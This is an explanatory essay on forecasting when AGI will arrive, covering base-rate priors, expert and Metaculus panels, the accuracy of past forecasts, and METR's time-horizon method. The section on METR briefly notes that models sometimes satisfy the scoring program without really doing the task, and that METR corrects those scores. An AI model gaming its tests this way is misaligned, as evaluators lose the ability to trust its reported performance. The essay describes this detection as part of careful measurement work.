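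The claim that continual learning is necessary would be wrong if an agent using only written notes did a whole job for months as well as an experienced employee. If developers do solve continual learning, one sign should be that customers become much more reluctant to switch agents, because switching would mean losing months of experience. Patel can currently start a software project with one company's agent and finish it with another's.

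### Slower growth in chips and money

Companies have improved AI partly by using far more computing power each year, and this growth cannot continue at its current rate. Wiblin reported that the world's available computing power was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20%. Better chips make up some of the difference, and AI companies are also taking a growing share of chip production from makers of phones, computers and games consoles. But if AI used a tenth of all chips and total output stayed the same, its use could triple only twice before it reached nine-tenths. After that, its use could grow only about as fast as chip production. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, and progress to slow afterward unless researchers find something new.

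A shortage of chips matters less if AI can keep improving through better software alone. Erdil considers the likelihood of this his main disagreement with the early forecasts. In a software-only singularity, AI would find increasingly efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

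The history of AI research gives Erdil's side some support. One AI researcher told Wiblin that a year of doctoral work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet the field did not progress hundreds of times faster, because the remaining problems became harder. Anthropic's progress also did not speed up radically when its research staff grew from tens to thousands. Automated researchers could face the same difficulty, although they would be far more numerous and might eventually have better ideas than any human.

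Erdil's forecast has moved earlier. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or roughly 2045. His median is now 2040. He also expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so his long forecast still allows for very capable AI well before 2040.

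Money has been less of a constraint in 2026 than many people expected. In July, Wiblin found that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. But chips became scarcer. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than it had in December, even though much better chips were available.

METR's finding about Anthropic is the year's main evidence against Erdil's view, because faster growth in computing power for training explained little of the speed-up. Tadepalli suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains a large part of it, in which case the supply of chips would still limit how fast AI progresses. Erdil's view would be most clearly refuted if AI progress kept accelerating after growth in computing power for both training and experiments had slowed. If Wiblin is right about chip production,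 that test will come around 2030, two or three years after the AI Futures Project expects the outcome to be obvious.

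## The case for starting from base rates

Both the early forecasters and their critics argue from the details of AI research, such as how quickly coding improves or how many chips factories can make. Many trained forecasters instead begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, and take its base rate as their starting probability. They then adjust for what is special about the case.

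The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called starting from base rates the outside view. Suppose a city wants to know when its new metro line will open. Its engineers can list every stage of the work and add up the months, but their total leaves out unforeseen problems. Records of earlier metro lines reflect the delays such problems caused. A forecaster who starts from those records also has to say how much each new piece of evidence should change the estimate, which makes it harder to get carried away by a vivid story.

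AGI has no record of past cases, because nobody has built it. Forecasters have to get their base rate from the long run of failures to build it so far or borrow one from other technologies.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a run of failures. AI research began as a field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. We can treat each year since then as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and assume that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial.

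For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail, given that the first n did:

P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

From 1956 to 2026, n is 70. The chance of failure next year is 71/72, so the chance of AGI is about 1.4%. Over the next ten years, the chance of failure is 71/81, so the chance of AGI is about 12%. It reaches 50% only in 2097, 71 years after 2026.

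Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that the rule is far too optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of one trial a year. With one trial a month, the chance for the first ten years would have been 99%. That choice now changes the ten-year figure only from 12.3% to 12.5%, but the initial optimism still affects the estimate because 70 yearly failures are too few to remove it.

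### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of research would succeed. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes:

P(no success in the next m years) = (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With larger values, the chances from 2026 are much lower:

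| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The failures so far barely change the estimates in the lower rows. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance per year would still be at 1/370 after 70 years of failure. Davidson therefore argued that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't be built soon. Anyone who in 2021 gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

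He used four reference classes to choose the first-trial probability:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
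| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most informative class. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered his conservative estimate because the list leaves out fields that failed. The technologies of 2020 serve as a check, because if each had a high chance of success, the method would predict more breakthroughs per decade than anyone believes in. He had the best data for mathematical conjectures but thought they resembled AGI least. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

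Counting calendar years also gives a year in which a handful of people work on AI the same weight as a year in which many thousands do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11%, so trials were accumulating unusually fast in AI. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system instead raised it to 15%, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. Part of that rise came from giving half the weight to a much later starting point, when the largest AI system first used as much computing power as a human brain uses in two weeks.

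Davidson then combined the methods, starting from a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial and that nobody could sensibly give one a probability. Davidson accepted that research is not a series of identical trials. He compared his model with one in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. That model gave much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because nobody could tell how many steps remained. The first-trial probability remains a matter of judgement, and it changes the answer more than anything else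 in the method.

### Other reference classes

A forecaster could instead treat AI progress as one of many exponential trends and ask how long such trends last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) noted that in May METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder is one year of human work, or about 2,000 hours, which is a little over nine doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, the AI Futures Project's April figure, it would reach that threshold in the second half of 2029 or slightly before.

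Laplace's rule can also estimate whether the trend will last that long. If it has already held for ten doublings, and each counts as a successful trial, the chance that it holds for nine more is 11/20, or 55%. The same formula gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years when the trials are years without AGI, but a more than 50% chance of an Automated Coder within about three years when the trials are doublings of a trend. An Automated Coder is an easier milestone than AGI, but the difference is still large.

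Public promises about AI are a less encouraging reference class. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions. Only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true on time. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. With one success in five, Laplace's rule gives the next such promise about a 29% chance of coming true on time. The sample is tiny, and the site's editors chose it by hand. Counting misses also doesn't show how late a prediction was. The ledger marks Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed, yet coding agents became really useful around the end of that year.

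The writer Benjamin Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it would have been about right to expect it in six to 18. That suggests multiplying the time they predict by one to three. In early 2026 some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues, which would become 2027 to 2038 after this adjustment. Todd's rule comes from only 18 months of predictions, so nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones.

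AGI belongs to all of these reference classes. It is an old ambition of a scientific field, the possible end of an exponential trend and something companies have promised. No class is obviously the right one, so forecasters who start from base rates can still disagree by decades, and should say which class they chose and why.

### What LEAP's panelists expect

Panels collect the judgement of many people who each weigh such considerations in their own way. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry. LEAP puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. About half of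 the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In June 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AGI will arrive, from a survey it ran in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

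The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The table compares them with the two priors, calculated from 2026.

| AGI by | Laplace's rule | Davidson's formula, starting at 1/300 | Median LEAP expert |
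|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 15% | 3% | 20% |
| 2050 | 25% | 6% | 40% |
| 2065 | 35% | 10% | 60% |
| 2100 | 51% | 17% | 80% |

The experts give AGI a higher chance than both priors do at every date, and a much higher chance than Davidson's does, but they expect it decades later than the AI Futures Project does. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance by 2100, with a slightly earlier median of 2047. They were much more doubtful in October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk then gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, though they were forecasting whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Three months later, Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%.

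The institute repeated a 2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, though it gave no AGI date from 2025 to compare with the new one. On the question's scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

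The groups differed more on when an AI agent will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts here, but the experts usually expected more progress where the two groups disagreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

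All three dates depend on a sharp slowdown. The horizon METR measured in May, just over three hours, would reach eight hours in about six months at the AI Futures Project's doubling times.

LEAP's wording creates another difficulty. The first LEAP report gave 23% as the average chance experts assigned to rapid AI progress by 2030. But titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would describe progress as rapid. A forecast of the panel's verdict can also differ from a forecast of events. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it was rapid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the panel calls it rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

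The institute corrected the report but defended asking about the panel's verdict, because researchers can score such answers for accuracy. The AGI question also depends on the panel's verdict, so an expert who expects AGI by a certain date but thinks other panelists will be slow to recognize it should give a later date.

### Why Metaculus gives earlier dates

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, give a much earlier date. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 people for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median for a weaker version was September 2027.

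A post preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists what the general system must do:

- Pass a very demanding Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human
- Assemble a detailed model car, or do something equivalent
- Score at least 75% on every subject of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 90% on average
- Solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt

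A system could do all this and still be a poor lawyer or too expensive to use, so it might pass Metaculus's test long before LEAP's. But LEAP has no robotics requirement. The different definitions probably explain some of the 20-year gap between the two medians, but nobody has measured how much. Even when the definition stays the same, Sarma and colleagues report that wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

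The Metaculus median also moves quickly. It was 2040 in October 2022 and April 2033 in February 2026, according to a saved copy on Longterm Wiki, so in at least one year it moved more than two years earlier. At one point between those dates, it was as early as mid-2030. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median for the weaker system had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has passed, and that median is now later.

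### Does the evidence outweigh the prior?

The main objection to base rates is that they leave out the most informative evidence. A forecaster who knew only the years of research, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power would not know that AI can now write software. Davidson listed this as a weakness in 2021, when he thought it made his near-term figures too high because AI was still so far from AGI, but by 2026 it probably makes them too low.

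One of his reference classes has also changed. Its rate implies that mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable conjectures a year, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were too slow partly because he gave weight to progress falling back to its slower pre-2024 pace. Expecting a return to the long-run average is usually sensible, but it made these forecasts worse.

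Defenders of base rates reply that a prior is only a starting point. Forecasters can update it with Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds by how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is coming within ten years than if it is not. If the evidence is ten times likelier, Laplace's 12% becomes 58%, and the 2.6% from Davidson's formula becomes 21%. If it is a hundred times likelier, the estimates become 93% and 73%. People who start far apart would therefore still have quite different plans after seeing moderate evidence, and would need strong evidence to bring them together.

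The disagreement then depends on how strong the evidence is. Fast progress on benchmarks, for example, should count for little against Erdil's late forecast, because it already allows for such progress. METR's finding about Anthropic should count for more, because many forecasters who expected a longer wait did not predict it. Davidson's calculations in November started from that finding rather than from his prior.

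## How past forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can check most forecasts of AGI for years, but many of the people who made them also predicted what AI would do in 2025 and 2026, and many of those predictions have now proved right or wrong. Nearly every group of forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the heads of AI companies tended to expect it to improve faster than it did.

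### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts a total of 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

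The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
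| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so these count as fewer than four separate failures. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

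Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, were at least as accurate as the typical participant. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasters who extrapolate, although the result covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

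The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, but found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert estimate was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

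Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that in September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

A 60% forecast for something that happens is not bad, but the experts clearly expected a longer wait. If the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies only about 6% in the first year, and even 81% implies only about 10%. Panelists who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower chance.

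Other forecasters did no better. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance at 38% on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the year's progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

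Forecasters were still underestimating AI progress in 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects keep producing estimates that are too slow. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they also underestimate AI progress. Their success was hard to predict too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen correctly expected one to two.

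### Other LEAP forecasts

AI has also overtaken several of LEAP's forecasts about benchmarks, some of them years early.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems that could take a doctoral student in mathematics several days | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
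| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute staff had told panelists that the current figure was 1.5 hours, and METR published the new measurement three days before the last answers were due. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours, so they expected about as much progress in the rest of the year as had occurred in those few weeks.

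The programming result looks like a bigger improvement than it is because the test was small. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, but four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in all.

Todd thinks he underestimated benchmark scores partly because he misjudged how they grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. But people who see a gain of two points often expect another two.

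### A survey with fixed dates

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, is a fairer test of whether forecasters lean one way, because every question had the same deadline. Its 421 respondents made predictions for the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

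| Measure | When the survey ran | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = expert reference) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
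| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI. But total revenue grew nearly fivefold, so even someone who started from the correct total of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, to $19 billion, would have guessed too low.

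Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still misjudge how much those scores matter.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and has repeatedly published her errors. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in 2025 and had predicted revenue of about $17 billion. She then underestimated progress. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In January she had also thought that AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper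 good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science by December.

### Dates set by AI companies

The leaders of AI companies have more often expected progress too soon. All four misses in the AI Forecast Ledger were predictions that something would happen sooner than it did, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Its grading of Sam Altman's forecast was strict, since he had said in January 2025 only that agents might join the workforce that year.

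Altman's forecast about AI innovators was more accurate. In a June 2025 essay, he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights. AI's results in mathematics this year clearly meet that description, though a lesser achievement than solving a Millennium problem would also have met it.

OpenAI has also set dates for automating its own research. In October 2025 Altman promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

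OpenAI does not seem to have shortened the tasks to meet its deadline. Half a year earlier, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had also described the intern's tasks as taking a person a few days. But at that time the company spoke of an "autonomous" intern, and the system it announced in September still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The definition also requires no minimum success rate, so a system could qualify while failing many of the longer tasks.

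OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that works under human supervision. That may be easier to build than the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to work without human help. Yet OpenAI's date is later than the one the AI Futures Project now considers likely, so OpenAI has been more cautious in public on this point than these outside forecasters.

### How *AI 2027* has done

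In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events. In February they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed they had described. At that pace, a development the scenario places ten months after publication would take about 15 months. Using data up to July, they raised the estimate to about 75%, and by October Todd was quoting 70 to 90%.

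The February estimate depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75%, but the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
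| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon forecast is harder to grade because the group had published a graph with an error. METR's 80% horizon had grown only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's model.

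The scenario's most important prediction, that AI would speed up AI research, looked too fast in February, after the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped researchers in early 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by November, METR's estimate for Anthropic put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Grading the scenario after one year could therefore have misled readers about its second year.

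Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rates the scenario much lower. Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the lengths in *AI 2027*. The scenario's lengths were more than 110 times those at either company. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so the group may have predicted the benchmark well and still badly overestimated what agents can do in an office.

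Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that description, isn't an independent judge because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but OpenAI was also impressed enough by the essay to hire Kokotajlo a year later.

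### Whether the errors run one way

Some of the apparent bias arises because forecasts that were too slow can be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that were too optimistic. If a panel predicts that AI will do something by 2040 and AI does it in 2026, the error is clear immediately, but if AI makes no progress, nobody can prove the panel too optimistic until 2040. This makes people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are, so the AI Digest's mixed results deserve more weight than a list of milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast.

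The bias also appears in forecasts for fixed dates. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated performance on all three language benchmarks. Cotra and Davidson, who built forecasting models, also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

Forecasters have underestimated AI revenue more consistently than benchmark performance. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, although it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. A possible exception is Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he thinks may be too high.

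Forecasts of AI's effects on society have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low. The AI Digest's respondents expected much more public concern about AI than there was, and some thought job losses would cause it. The respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high" during 2025, which it did. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. In LEAP, the usual forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

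Past results suggest that forecasts for the next year or two will be more accurate if they extend recent trends and allow for some acceleration. They are much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because people with very different dates have been about equally accurate so far. The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, including the one about AGI, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

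## Do long benchmark tasks mean dependable agents at work?

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which METR measures on tidy tasks that a computer can score. Employers mainly want to know whether an agent will finish ordinary work without someone standing by to intervene. OpenAI and Google have now published data on how agents do on tasks from the companies' own staff, and the agents do much worse than METR's results would suggest.

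### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR takes its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. A fourth person who gives up after eight hours doesn't change the length, because failed attempts are excluded.

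An AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's staff look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, and change those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which for this purpose can take the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR plots h against each model's release date, and the slope of the line through the best models gives the doubling time.

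METR uses "long task" to mean a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system for a week is a long task, because each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Much office work consists of many short tasks, so an agent with a modest time horizon could take over a good deal of it if it were reliable enough at each task.

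The people METR hires know nothing about a project when they start, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's work. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about the horizon in accounting.

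### Doubling times and the newest values

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR 2026). The new estimate of the doubling time for recent years was about four months. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, so modest changes to individual estimates were enough to shorten the doubling time by almost a fifth.

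*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by the 20 November update from Kinniment and colleagues, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's August 2025 measurement of GPT-5's horizon, 2 hours and 17 minutes, gives a rough check. Reaching 40 hours about 15 months later took just over four doublings, which is nearly the same pace.

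A forecaster can use these figures to estimate when the horizon will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours, the limit of METR's older tasks, to 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The table also shows the calculation starting from a 40-hour week.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
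| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 months | 8 months | 14 months |

Counting from November 2026, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive in the summer of 2027 if growth continues at its recent pace, or around the start of 2028 if it slows to its earlier pace.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

METR has few very long tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Hiring several experts to spend a week on the same problem is expensive, so METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data. Cotra gave these reasons for not taking the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.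 The tasks METR added in November extend the range, but their lengths are also largely estimates.

Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

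GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so its successors had to cross this easy stretch. Some of the rapid growth METR measured from 2024 may come from that rather than from faster progress. But growth was just as fast from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and all of that growth happened above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily again.

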